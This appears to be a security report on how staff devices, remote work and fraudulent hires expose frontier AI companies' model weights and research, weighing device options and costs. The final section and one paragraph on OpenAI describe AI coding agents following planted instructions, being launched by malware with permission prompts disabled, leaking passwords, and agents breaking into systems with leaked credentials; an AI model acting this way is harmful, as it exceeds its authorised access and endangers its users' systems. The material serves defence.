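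The worker has to appear to be in the United States, so an American accomplice, whom prosecutors call a facilitator, receives the company's laptop and keeps it running at home. A house with many such laptops is called a "laptop farm". Fortune (2025) reported that agents who raided Christina Chapman's home in 2023 photographed rows of computers, each labelled with an employer and a stolen identity. Chapman had installed remote-access software on the laptops. Employers can block or detect such software on devices they manage.

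Other farms use a keyboard-video-mouse (KVM) switch, hardware that connects to the laptop and lets someone far away see the screen and type. The laptop receives what looks like ordinary typing from a person at the desk. A rule that staff may work only on managed devices does not prevent this, because the laptop belongs to the company. A location check shows an American home, and the worker has the correct password. If the login needs a hardware key, the facilitator can plug it in and touch it.

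Prosecutions give some idea of the scale.

| Case | Employers | Money involved | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, New Jersey | More than 100 | More than $5 million in revenue for North Korea | Sentenced to 108 and 92 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko, Kyiv, who sold stolen identities | 40 | More than $1.4 million forfeited | Sentenced to 60 months |
| Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena, Pennsylvania and Texas | About 70 | More than $3 million | Charged in 2026 |
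| Kim Kwang Jin and three others | Two | More than $900,000 in stolen virtual currency | Charged in 2025, at large |

The Wang case involved more than 80 stolen identities and hundreds of company computers in private homes, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Didenko's figures come from the department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. Agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices shortly before the charges against Bostelle and Pena became public, according to Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (2026). Otto's *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (2026) gives the total number of people charged.

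Both of the larger schemes brought in an average of $40,000 to $50,000 per employer. That is a few months of a programmer's pay, which suggests that most of these workers wanted wages and did not stay long. Some took more than wages. Between January and April 2024, a member of the Wang scheme used a company laptop to access technical files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and stole data covered by US arms export rules. This is the closest public parallel to a theft from a frontier AI company, although the stolen data was military and nothing in the court papers suggests that it included model weights.

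In the Kim indictment, the Justice Department alleges that two North Koreans got jobs at an Atlanta blockchain company and a Serbian token company, and waited until their employers trusted them with virtual currency before stealing it. One allegedly took about $740,000 by changing the code that controlled the funds. The other allegedly took about $175,000, and had also recommended a third North Korean, whom the Serbian company hired. Employers usually have more trust in applicants recommended by a colleague, so a fraudulent employee can weaken the checks on others by referring them.

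To make the scheme harder, the FBI recommends that employers contact previous employers and universities directly, meet new staff in person where possible, compare bank details across employees, and send equipment only to the address on the worker's identity document. The FBI (2025) also warns that fraudulent workers often get in through contract work, so companies need to know how their staffing agencies check people.

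The schemes are adapting, however. Greig reports on an October 2026 FBI notice describing Americans who are paid to sit interviews, appear on camera, give fingerprints and take urine tests in place of the real worker. If the owner of an identity cooperates, the face, documents and address all match, so one in-person meeting shows only that such a person exists. Regular office work is a much better test, since a stand-in would have to do the job in front of colleagues. According to the same notice, North Koreans increasingly pass their assignments on to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria, so an employer's code may reach people the original fraudster has never met. Some workers have threatened to leak company data after losing their jobs.

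A security clearance does not rule out involvement in North Korean remote-employment schemes either. The FBI says the people running these schemes now seek identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a clearance. Potomac Local News' *Gainesville man pleads guilty in North Korean remote-employment scheme* (2026) reports that one American who admitted helping North Korean workers held a top secret clearance.

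AI companies are among the targets. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 stock-market filing that it has been and expects to be "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*). This sentence reports something that has already happened, whereas many of the risks companies list in such filings are hypothetical and included partly to protect against lawsuits. The passage Constantin quotes doesn't name a country, give a number or suggest that any of these applicants were hired. But if 100 false applicants applied each year and the company caught 99% of them, it would still hire one a year on average.

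### Which routes have good evidence

The evidence is strongest for stolen session tokens, deceptive phone calls and remote portals without MFA. Forensic investigators, a state regulator and a chief executive testifying to Congress have described how each led to serious damage. None of these methods depends on anything specific to the companies involved, so there is no good reason to think an AI company would be immune.

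Criminal convictions show that American companies have hired large numbers of workers using false identities. There is less evidence that these workers steal valuable technology, and there is no public case of one doing so at a frontier AI company. An intelligence service could use the same method to steal research secrets, and the workers it placed would have good reason to behave better than a fraudster who wants several salaries at once.

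Governments and Microsoft have documented attackers hijacking home routers and stealing passwords and tokens from some victims. Using an employee's router to carry out a major theft at the employer is technically plausible, but there is no public example. There is even less evidence of attackers using the employee's own router to make a stolen login look local. A company with a limited security budget should fix its logins and hiring checks before it worries much about routers, though it can cover most of the router risk cheaply with a VPN and strict certificate checks on managed laptops.

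## What is known about AI companies' own exposure

Frontier AI companies publish little about attacks on their own staff and systems. Most public information comes from company statements, court filings and people who spoke to reporters anonymously. A company knows the most about a break-in on its own network, but it chooses what to publish. Prosecutors have to defend their claims in court, though a charge is only an allegation until conviction. Readers can't question an anonymous source, so such reports deserve more weight when other evidence supports them.

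Nearly all of what is known concerns OpenAI, so it is a poor basis for ranking the companies by exposure. OpenAI may be more exposed than its rivals, or it may publish more and have more former staff who are willing to talk.

### Two infected devices at OpenAI

The clearest public case of an attack through staff devices at a frontier AI company comes from OpenAI's own account, *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, published on 13 May 2026. TanStack is a set of open-source components for building websites, which developers install through npm, a public catalogue of code packages. Attackers had inserted malware into TanStack as part of a wider campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud.

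The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. It then accessed some of the internal code repositories those employees could reach and sent out credentials. OpenAI says the attackers took "limited credential material" from the repositories and no other information or code.

OpenAI isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended user sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. It also hired an unnamed outside forensics firm. Replacing all the credentials was the right decision, given what happened after LastPass left one stolen key in place.

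The repositories also contained signing certificates, which prove to a phone or computer that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief with a working certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates for its iOS, macOS, Windows and Android apps, and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. Cancelling the old Mac certificate at once could have blocked people from installing or first opening genuine apps, so OpenAI instead arranged for a block on new notarisations for apps signed with it. Notarisation is a clearance that macOS looks for before it opens a new app. Until the deadline, a fake app signed with the old certificate would have run only if the user overrode a macOS warning.

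After an earlier incident involving Axios, another open-source package, OpenAI had begun to defend against this kind of attack by sending out new settings for the software that installs packages. One setting, a minimum release age, makes the installer ignore any package published too recently, which gives other people time to find malware in it. OpenAI was also adding software that checks where new packages come from. The two infected devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

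OpenAI evidently managed both devices, since it was partway through changing their settings, so a rule that staff may work only on managed devices would have made no difference. The speed and order of the rollout mattered more. If a new setting has reached 99% of a company's 1,000 devices, ten are still exposed, and a supply chain attack can infect any of those that installs the compromised package. A company can update the devices of people with the most access first, or block each device from the code repositories until it has the new settings.

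OpenAI says it found no evidence that the attackers reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials. It also found no malware signed with its certificates, and says customers' passwords and keys were not affected. How reassuring this is depends on how good OpenAI's logs are. In the statement, OpenAI doesn't say how many repositories were involved, how long the malware was active, or whether the employees were at home or in the office. It also doesn't mention model weights by name, though "intellectual property" presumably includes them.

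The attackers plausibly left the code alone, because this malware was built to collect credentials from whichever companies it reached. A spy with the same access would have had strong reason to take the code.

### From a public forum to OpenAI's code

Three researchers at the security firm Hacktron used Anthropic's AI model Claude to get into an internal OpenAI code repository in less than 72 hours, without infecting any employee's device. They began on 23 July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026), and published their account in September.

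The researchers started with OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from another company, Discourse. The forum accepted image uploads, and a flaw in the code that processed them let the researchers take control of the forum's server with a specially made image. They then used a second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets people use one account for several services. This flaw exposed the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, and their accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool (Bradbury, 2026, *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*).

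Some of those people worked at OpenAI. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers could take over several employees' accounts. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's organisation on GitHub, where developers store and share code. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's private main repository. They stopped there and did not read the source code. According to Hacktron, accounts like these could also connect to Slack and Outlook, so an attacker might have reached staff chat and email.

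OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report. On 1 September it paid the team $6,500, and said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse". Its bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, did not cover tests of the forum software. The payment looks small for a route into the main code repository of a frontier AI company. OpenAI has since said it will more than quadruple rewards for critical findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). If the increase applied to a finding like this one, the payment would be more than $26,000.

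Most of the details come from Hacktron, which sells security tools and benefits from a dramatic story. But OpenAI paid for the finding and commented on it, so there is little reason to doubt the main facts.

Device rules alone would not have prevented this intrusion, because it did not involve the employee's laptop. OpenAI could have kept the login for its public forum separate from accounts with access to internal code. It could also have required a managed device to open any account connected to that code, although this would have helped only if the flawed login system had enforced it. Staff increasingly give work to AI tools that act with the staff member's own access. An attacker who controls such a tool may not need the laptop, and a remote-work policy that lists only laptops and phones does not cover these tools.

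The use of Claude also affects how a company should read RAND's scale of attackers. Bradbury reports that the researchers found the image flaw with Claude Opus 4.8 but could not build a reliable attack with it. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, they used it to build a working attack overnight. Three people working for three days is nine person-days, which is less than the several weeks of work by one capable person that RAND's second-lowest level allows. These were skilled professionals, and the comparison leaves out the cost of running the model. Even so, a company that chose its defences by the number of people and weeks an attack takes should probably assume that its likely attackers have moved up a level since RAND published the scale in 2024.

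### Years of warnings from staff

OpenAI's staff had worried about this kind of access for years, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from November. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

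The main complaint was that access to internal information was too broad. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository (a monorepo), and anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in Slack. The monorepo's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

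Hacktron's work supports part of this account. The researchers opened their pull request in OpenAI's private monorepo and needed only one employee's account to reach it. If most of a company's code is in one place, an infected device belonging to almost any programmer can expose most of it.

OpenAI disputes the broader account. It told Reuters that the monorepo does not contain all of its code, critical details of its models, or the model weights, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. One of Reuters' anonymous sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. "Much of" means that some sensitive work may be kept elsewhere, and no outsider has published a check of the claim. If OpenAI is right, the Hacktron researchers would have needed at least one more step to reach the weights, but perhaps not to reach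 many of the algorithmic insights.

One person told Reuters that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. In its 2 November announcement, which EconoTimes summarises, OpenAI instead said that 25% of its product engineers had taken part in a "sprint" to find and fix weaknesses. A sprint is usually short, so the figure doesn't show that a quarter of these engineers now work on security permanently. OpenAI plans another sprint with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems.

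The sources also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models. OpenAI says its internal tools now get regular reviews. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026), first published in *The New York Times*, is based on emails that the newspaper saw. It reports that two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time.

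Months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems and the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. *The Defender's Window*, a post by OpenAI president Greg Brockman, explains that the agents combined previously unknown flaws with account credentials that had leaked onto the internet. The post doesn't identify the owners of those accounts. The incident shows that leaked credentials are useful to AI agents as well as to human thieves, though it did not start on a staff device.

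Two former employees have criticised OpenAI's security under their own names. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Leopold Aschenbrenner had earlier warned in a memo that Chinese intelligence, among others, might be able to get into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI dismissed him and told *The New York Times* that the memo had nothing to do with it. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging. Digital Trends reports that the company believed the intruder was one person with no ties to a foreign government.

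Similar complaints about other AI companies are older and vaguer. In June 2024, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, told The Washington Times (2024) what it had learned from insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, gave the example of staff working on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. Gladstone had also heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision.

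Gladstone would not link any practice to a particular company, to protect its sources. Working in cafés puts research insights at risk more than weights. A frontier model is far too big for a laptop, so the unsupervised experiments presumably used smaller models or remote access. Gladstone gave no figure for how common these practices were. Its account is now more than two years old, so it can't show how these companies work today.

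### The alleged recorder in a conference room

On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it had charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco offices. Agents had arrested the engineer the previous Friday, and OpenAI ended the engineer's employment, according to SecurityWeek's *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The charges are allegations, and the engineer's lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

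AsiaOne gives more detail from the court papers. Someone had concealed the recorder in toilet paper. A surveillance camera image dated 5 October shows a man, whom prosecutors identify as the engineer, looking behind the television where the device was. The engineer also allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI staff to search for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reports that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal, who was trying to recruit the engineer for a new AI venture.

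If the charge is true, stricter rules on home working would not have helped, because the engineer was allowed to be in the building. Laptop controls also cannot stop a recorder in a meeting room from picking up conversation. The allegation is consistent with the view of the experts RAND consulted, who ranked human intelligence (spying through people) above devices as a risk to algorithmic insights.

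The alleged use of the search tool is more relevant to remote work. An employee who once had to know which folder to open, or whom to ask, can now type a question and get an answer drawn from across the company's documents. An attacker who takes over the employee's session from outside can do the same. Companies therefore need to limit both who can log in to such a tool and what it returns to each person.

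### What the companies do now

The best recent description of office security comes from a November 2026 *Financial Times* report, which Constantin summarises. Some of the report's details come from an unnamed person familiar with each company's plans.

OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what one newspaper calls "tented spaces". It keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. It has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its global head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, sits on its board.

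Anthropic told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. It has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching for threats among its own staff. In its stock-market filing, the company warns that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join, which is a good reason to continue vetting after hiring. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights.

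Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This should reduce the number of people who overhear research or see it on a screen. It helps much less if researchers also open the same documents at home, and the report describing these restrictions doesn't cover whether they may.

Google DeepMind has made fewer details public. In 2023 it told members of the US House of Representatives that it was rethinking how it published and shared research because of concern about how China would use that research. It responded to Gladstone's findings in 2024 only by saying that it takes security seriously.

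None of these accounts gives a rule on remote work or personal devices. Brockman's post describes OpenAI's defences in detail but doesn't mention home networks or staff laptops. He writes that AI models check new code, sort almost all security alerts before a person sees them, and search constantly for ways into the company's systems. He also promises to give each person and program only the access they need. The TanStack statement comes closest, since it implies that OpenAI controls the settings on at least some staff devices, but it doesn't address whether employees may also use their own.

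The companies may well have rules on home devices and remote work but keep them private, since publishing them would also tell attackers what to expect. But for regulators and customers judging a company's exposure, a restricted office floor and a former intelligence officer on staff are weak evidence of what employees can access remotely.

### No public case of weights stolen through a staff device

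| Event or claim | Type of evidence | Did attackers compromise a staff device? | What they reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack malware at OpenAI, May 2026 | Company statement | Yes, two | Some code repositories; they took credentials |
| Hacktron's intrusion into OpenAI, July 2026 | Hacktron's account; OpenAI confirmed the finding | No; they took over employees' accounts | The main code repository; they did not read the code |
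| Wide access to code and research notes at OpenAI | Anonymous sources, partly disputed by OpenAI | No attack described | Not applicable |
| Recorder at OpenAI, October 2026 | Court filing, unproven | No | Not public |
| Café working at unnamed AI companies, by 2024 | Anonymous insiders, through Gladstone | No attack described | Not applicable |

Nobody stole a frontier model's weights in any of these cases, through a staff device or otherwise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Court cases about stolen AI technology have involved documents instead. For example, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of taking thousands of pages of trade secrets, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

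The lack of a public case is only limited evidence of safety, because companies don't always have to disclose a theft. OpenAI had a practical reason to disclose the TanStack incident, since Mac users had to update their apps. A company would not have that reason to disclose a theft of model weights or research notes, because customers wouldn't need to do anything. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging systems became public only when *The New York Times* reported it the following year.

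A company may not know that its model has been stolen, because a government that steals a model can use it privately, or learn from it and release something that looks different. Gladstone's Edouard Harris passed on a story about a security official at one AI company who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no Chinese model resembling the company's work had appeared.

AI companies are bad at keeping secrets. Five people talked to Reuters about how OpenAI stored its research notes, so a theft of model weights that many employees knew about would probably have leaked. It is less certain whether there have been thefts that nobody noticed or that only a few people know about.

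The lack of any public case of stolen frontier model weights is more reassuring if most such thefts would become public. Someone who starts out 30% confident that an attacker has already stolen a frontier model's weights should lower that figure to about 4% if nine in ten such thefts would come to light. If only one in five would, the figure should fall only to about 26%.

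## Choosing the devices staff work on

LastPass lost its customers' backups through a home computer it did not manage, but in 2026 malware also infected two devices that OpenAI did manage. A company therefore has to decide what staff may do on a device as well as who owns it. *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device Security* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains the US government's general advice, and RAND's 2026 study still cites it. NIST advises organisations to assume that attackers will get hold of some devices and infect others. It suggests giving more access to devices that the organisation controls more closely, so company computers might reach many systems, personal computers a limited set, and personal phones only one or two low-risk services such as webmail.

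The official guidance lists controls but not prices, so the costs in this section are based on assumed round numbers. A $2,000 laptop that lasts four years, plus $200 a year for the software that manages and protects it, comes to $700 a year per person.

### Personal and managed laptops

The cheapest option lets employees work on their own computers and relies on login checks. The company requires multi-factor authentication and may refuse computers with an outdated operating system. This stops a thief who has only a password, but does little against malware on the computer, which can record typing, copy session tokens or use the account while the employee is logged in. The company can't patch the computer and may have no right to examine it after a breach. The direct cost is perhaps $60 per person for two hardware login keys, one of them a spare.

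A researcher at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, wrote, "You cannot do all your organization's functions securely with just BYOD" (bring your own device). The agency wanted employers to remove administrator access from personal devices. That seems the minimum for an AI company too, since an administrator's home computer can expose far more than its owner's files.

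The company can give each employee one managed laptop for both work and private use. This roughly matches the lowest of three levels in Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story*, which Microsoft considers suitable for general developers. Staff can install their own applications and visit any website, but the laptop must run endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches for suspicious behaviour and helps the security team respond. If work systems reject all other computers, attackers can no longer get in through an infected home computer. A lost laptop is also less of a risk, because the company can encrypt it and wipe it remotely. But private downloads arrive on the work machine, and a browser can copy work passwords to a personal account, as happened at Okta. This option costs the full $700 a year.

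A stricter company bars personal use, blocks personal browser profiles, removes employees' right to change the system, and allows only approved applications. Microsoft's middle level is similar, although it still permits email and general web browsing. That level suits people who don't need to modify or debug their computers, which excludes many AI researchers. Microsoft warns that the restrictions can hurt productivity if staff can't get approved software quickly. If one support worker costing $150,000 a year handles requests from 200 people, that adds $750 per person, for a total of about $1,450.

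Separate browsers are a compromise between those two. One browser holds the work logins and opens only approved sites, and the employee uses another for everything else. A malicious extension in the personal browser can't read the work sessions. Malware on the laptop itself may be able to read both, so separate browsers protect less well than a second computer.

### Why malware can see into a virtual desktop

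A virtual desktop keeps files in the data centre, whereas a VPN lets applications on the employee's laptop open them. According to NIST, a VPN protects data only between the device and the company's gateway, not data stored on the device. The company can also discard a virtual desktop after each session and start the next session with a clean one. NIST therefore considers virtual desktops particularly helpful for personal devices.

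Malware on the laptop can still record and interfere with the session. Keystrokes pass through the laptop before the connection encrypts them, so a keylogger can record them. The laptop also has to display the desktop, so malware can copy the picture. Once the employee has passed the MFA check, malware can send its own clicks and keystrokes into the open session, and the data centre can't easily distinguish them from the employee's.

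Remote desktop access helps to protect model weights because copying data from screen images is slow. Even if malware could extract a megabyte every second, one terabyte would take more than 11 days. The slow speed does not protect a training method described on a single page, which malware could copy in a moment. The company has to turn off shared folders and the shared clipboard, or the attacker can copy files out directly.

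The Australian Cyber Security Centre ranks three ways of combining an ordinary desktop with one for sensitive administration. Its first choice is to run both desktops in the data centre and give the employee a simple terminal. Its second is a physical machine for sensitive work, with email and the web in a remote virtual desktop. Its third, which many companies would try first, is an ordinary computer from which staff open a sensitive virtual desktop. This option ranks last because an attacker on the ordinary computer can use keylogging or saved passwords to get into the virtual desktop.

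NIST's favorable view of virtual desktops is compatible with the Australian ranking because the two address different dangers. A virtual desktop helps keep files off a computer that someone later steals or infects, but it offers poor protection while malware is running on that computer. Microsoft says more generally that a session can't be more secure than the device it starts from.

If a virtual desktop costs $50 a month, this option comes to about $1,300 a year including an ordinary managed laptop, and more if the desktop needs AI chips. NIST advises keeping remote control of an employee's own office computer for exceptional cases, even though it may look cheaper, because the company must then secure every such computer almost as well as a server.

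### A separate machine for sensitive work

A privileged access workstation is a computer used only for sensitive work, usually administering important systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says it should have no access to the internet or email and no connection to ordinary staff computers. Ideally it connects to the systems being managed through a jump box, a hardened server that all administrative actions pass through. The employee uses a second computer for everything else.

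Blocking internet access on administrators' devices removes the usual ways for malware to arrive. Cloud systems need an exception because administrators have to reach them over the internet, but the company can allow only the necessary addresses and have the cloud service refuse administrators' connections from any other device.

A dishonest administrator can still misuse a privileged access workstation, and someone can still install a compromised update on it. The workstation also has to be in place early. *Configure Tactical Privileged Access Workstation*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that these machines take time to set up and won't protect a network from an intruder who already has privileged access.

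A second managed machine brings the yearly cost to about $1,400, but the lost time costs more. Someone who loses ten minutes on each of 220 working days loses about 37 hours a year, or $5,500 at $150 an hour. MSEndpointMgr, a site for people who manage company devices, describes the design as complex and easy to get wrong, and lists resistance from experienced administrators among the biggest hurdles.

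The case for a work machine without web access is strongest for the few people who administer logins, weight storage and the device-management system. The Australian agency reports that intruders had gained significant privileged access in most of the government network breaches it handled. Such a machine would be nearly useless to a researcher who spends the day reading papers and trying out other people's code.

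### Keys, bound tokens and device checks

Hardware login keys resist fake login pages, even when the employee doesn't notice a misspelt address, because they tie each login to a web address. When an employee registers a key with a service, the key creates two linked numbers. The key keeps the private number and the service stores the public one. At login, the service sends a random challenge, the browser adds the address of the open page, and the key signs the result with its private number. On a fake page the address is wrong, so either the key finds no matching registration or the real service rejects the signature.

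A six-digit code has no such tie, so attackers will look for a way to log in with a code instead of the key. If the service accepts a code from anyone who claims to have lost the key, or the help desk resets logins over the phone, the key adds little protection.

Keys also don't protect the session after login. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger write in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) that no software can reliably stop malware from copying session cookies on any operating system, so Google limits how long a stolen cookie works. Chrome has the computer's security chip create a private key that nobody can export. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only when Chrome proves that it still has the key, so a thief who takes a cookie to another computer soon loses access.

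Google turned this on by default in May 2026 for users of its Workspace office software in Chrome on Windows, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" but give no figure. In April they were still extending the system to Macs and to single sign-on, which most large companies use. Each website also has to add support for it. Malware that stays on the laptop can keep working through the laptop's browser. The binding covers browser cookies, so it would probably not have protected the Amazon tokens stolen from the Safe{Wallet} developer.

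Device checks determine whether a computer may connect. The company's management software gives each laptop a certificate and reports whether its disk is encrypted, its updates are current and its EDR is running. The login system refuses any laptop whose report doesn't meet the company's rules. The rules can also cover package settings like those OpenAI was still rolling out. But a laptop that passes every check can still have malware. And if the system checks only at login, a stolen token may still work on a computer that would fail the check.

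### Delaying new software packages

Developers routinely install other people's code, and a malicious package runs with the developer's access. One defense is a minimum release age, like the one OpenAI was introducing, which blocks new package versions until they have been public for a set time. How long that time should be depends on how quickly someone else finds the malware.

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. Kurmi (2025), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, reports that these versions stayed available for just over five hours, so waiting a day before installing new releases would have been enough to avoid them. A day would have been too short in December 2022, when a malicious package posed as part of the nightly version of PyTorch, a library many AI researchers use, for about five days. A week would have been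 long enough. Neither delay would have helped in 2024 with XZ Utils, a compression library in which attackers hid a back door that went unnoticed for about five weeks.

A week's delay is probably a sensible default. It adds almost nothing to equipment costs, but it holds back urgent security fixes, so somebody has to be able to approve exceptions the same day. A company can go further with version pinning, which restricts each project to specific versions that someone has reviewed. Pinning requires more reviewing, and old flaws stay in place until someone updates the list.

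### Five options against five routes

The table assesses each device option with no hardware keys, bound tokens or package delays in place. For the four options with company machines, work systems are assumed to refuse logins from all other computers. Employees open the virtual desktop on a managed laptop that they may also use privately.

| Option | Infected home computer | Synced personal account | Stolen session token | Poisoned package | False login page |
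|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal device with login checks | Open: it may be the work computer | Open: the browser can save work passwords to the account | Open: a copied token works elsewhere | Open: the company can't control what the owner installs | Open: the attacker can pass on the MFA code |
| Managed laptop for everything | Blocked: it can't log in | Partly blocked: passwords leak, but most fail on other computers | Open: the check came before the theft | Open: the package runs with the developer's access | Blocked: the attacker's computer fails the check |
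| Managed laptop, no personal use | Blocked: it can't log in | Blocked: the browser refuses personal profiles | Partly blocked: fewer infections, but a copied token still works | Partly blocked: developers usually need exceptions | Blocked: the attacker's computer fails the check |
| Virtual desktop from a managed laptop | Blocked: it can't open the desktop | Partly blocked: the laptop's own browser can still sync | Partly blocked: inner tokens stay in the data centre, but malware can use the session | Partly blocked: a clean restart removes it, perhaps after it has stolen something | Blocked: the attacker can't open the desktop |
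| Separate machine for sensitive work | Blocked: it has no route to the sensitive systems | Blocked: the machine has no personal accounts | Partly blocked: malware rarely gets in, but a copied token still works | Partly blocked: no public packages, but approved software can be poisoned | Blocked: the machine can't open the page |

Moving from personal devices to managed laptops closes two of the five routes, for about $700 a person. No device option fully closes the token and package routes, so bound tokens and package delays are worth funding before a second computer for every employee. Hardware keys would close the route in the last column even on personal devices. They are still worth having on company laptops because some systems will end up outside the device check.

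### RAND's device measures by level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place many of these controls on their scale for protecting algorithmic insights. They present the list of controls at each level as a rough guide to what that level would require, and advise against using the lists as a compliance checklist.

| Level | Main measures for staff devices |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | EDR on every device that stores insights or administers systems that do; macros (small programs inside office documents) off by default |
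| ISL2 | Central management of every phone, laptop and tablet that reaches insights; encrypted disks; approved browser extensions only |
| ISL3 | No personal devices for AI research; separate browsers; proof that a device meets the rules; pinned package versions; limits on copying, printing and screen capture; occasional inspections, sometimes by taking a device apart |
| ISL4 | No external AI coding assistants; phones in a hardened mode; no outside devices in secure research areas; regular replacement of hardware in critical environments |

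The ISL3 ban on personal devices applies even where staff could technically work on one through a VPN or remote desktop. It is stricter than NIST's tiers, probably because malware on a personal computer could copy a training recipe from the screen. At ISL2 the company must manage the device but need not own it, so an employee could enrol a personal phone.

On this scale, an AI company that wants protection against crime syndicates should already have stopped using personal devices for research. This is one of the cheaper ISL3 measures, and a company could adopt it long before finishing the rest.

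### AI agents that act as the employee

Coding agents are AI tools that read a project, write code, install packages and run commands on the developer's computer. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, points out that such an agent has the developer's privileges, loads material from strangers and can act with little or no review. Outsiders can therefore give the agent instructions, which it may carry out with the developer's privileges. Trent recommends treating it as untrusted code.

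Besides stealing login keys, the Nx malware looked for AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's computer. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* shows that it started them with their permission prompts switched off and told them to search the computer's files. This gave the attackers a capable search tool they didn't have to write. Kurmi calls it the first known case of attackers using developers' AI assistants this way.

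AI coding tools also give attackers new credentials to steal and new software to tamper with. Symantec found in October 2026 that the Aoki infostealer can take keys and tokens from several coding assistants, including Claude and Gemini (Coker, 2026, *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*). On 29 October, attackers put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor. It stayed there for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempted back door (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*).

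A package delay might not have caught that copy, because the attackers put it directly on the servers that delivered extensions, where it could have passed for an existing release. Pinning can also fail. Trent describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in September 2026. Four leading coding agents asked for the reviewed version of a plugin but never checked that the code they received matched it. Companies therefore need to check not only the code's age and version number but also the code itself, for example against its publisher's signature.

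A coding assistant can expose passwords without an attacker being involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports on one that couldn't find a settings file during a routine code review. It instead read all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs share, often including passwords) and exposed live passwords.

The best protection is to limit what the agent can find. A company can run it in an isolated environment that holds only the current project, with credentials that expire within hours and give access only to what the task needs. Passwords belong in a vault rather than in files or variables that any program can read. RAND's ISL3 list already calls for developers to download unknown code in a separate environment, and the agent could run there too.

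RAND's ISL4 ban covers AI assistants that send material to an outside vendor. It keeps research code away from the vendor's staff and anyone who breaks into the vendor's systems. A frontier AI company can comply more easily than most because it can run its own model on its own servers. But the ban doesn't stop an in-house agent with the developer's full access from following a malicious instruction or reading the wrong file.

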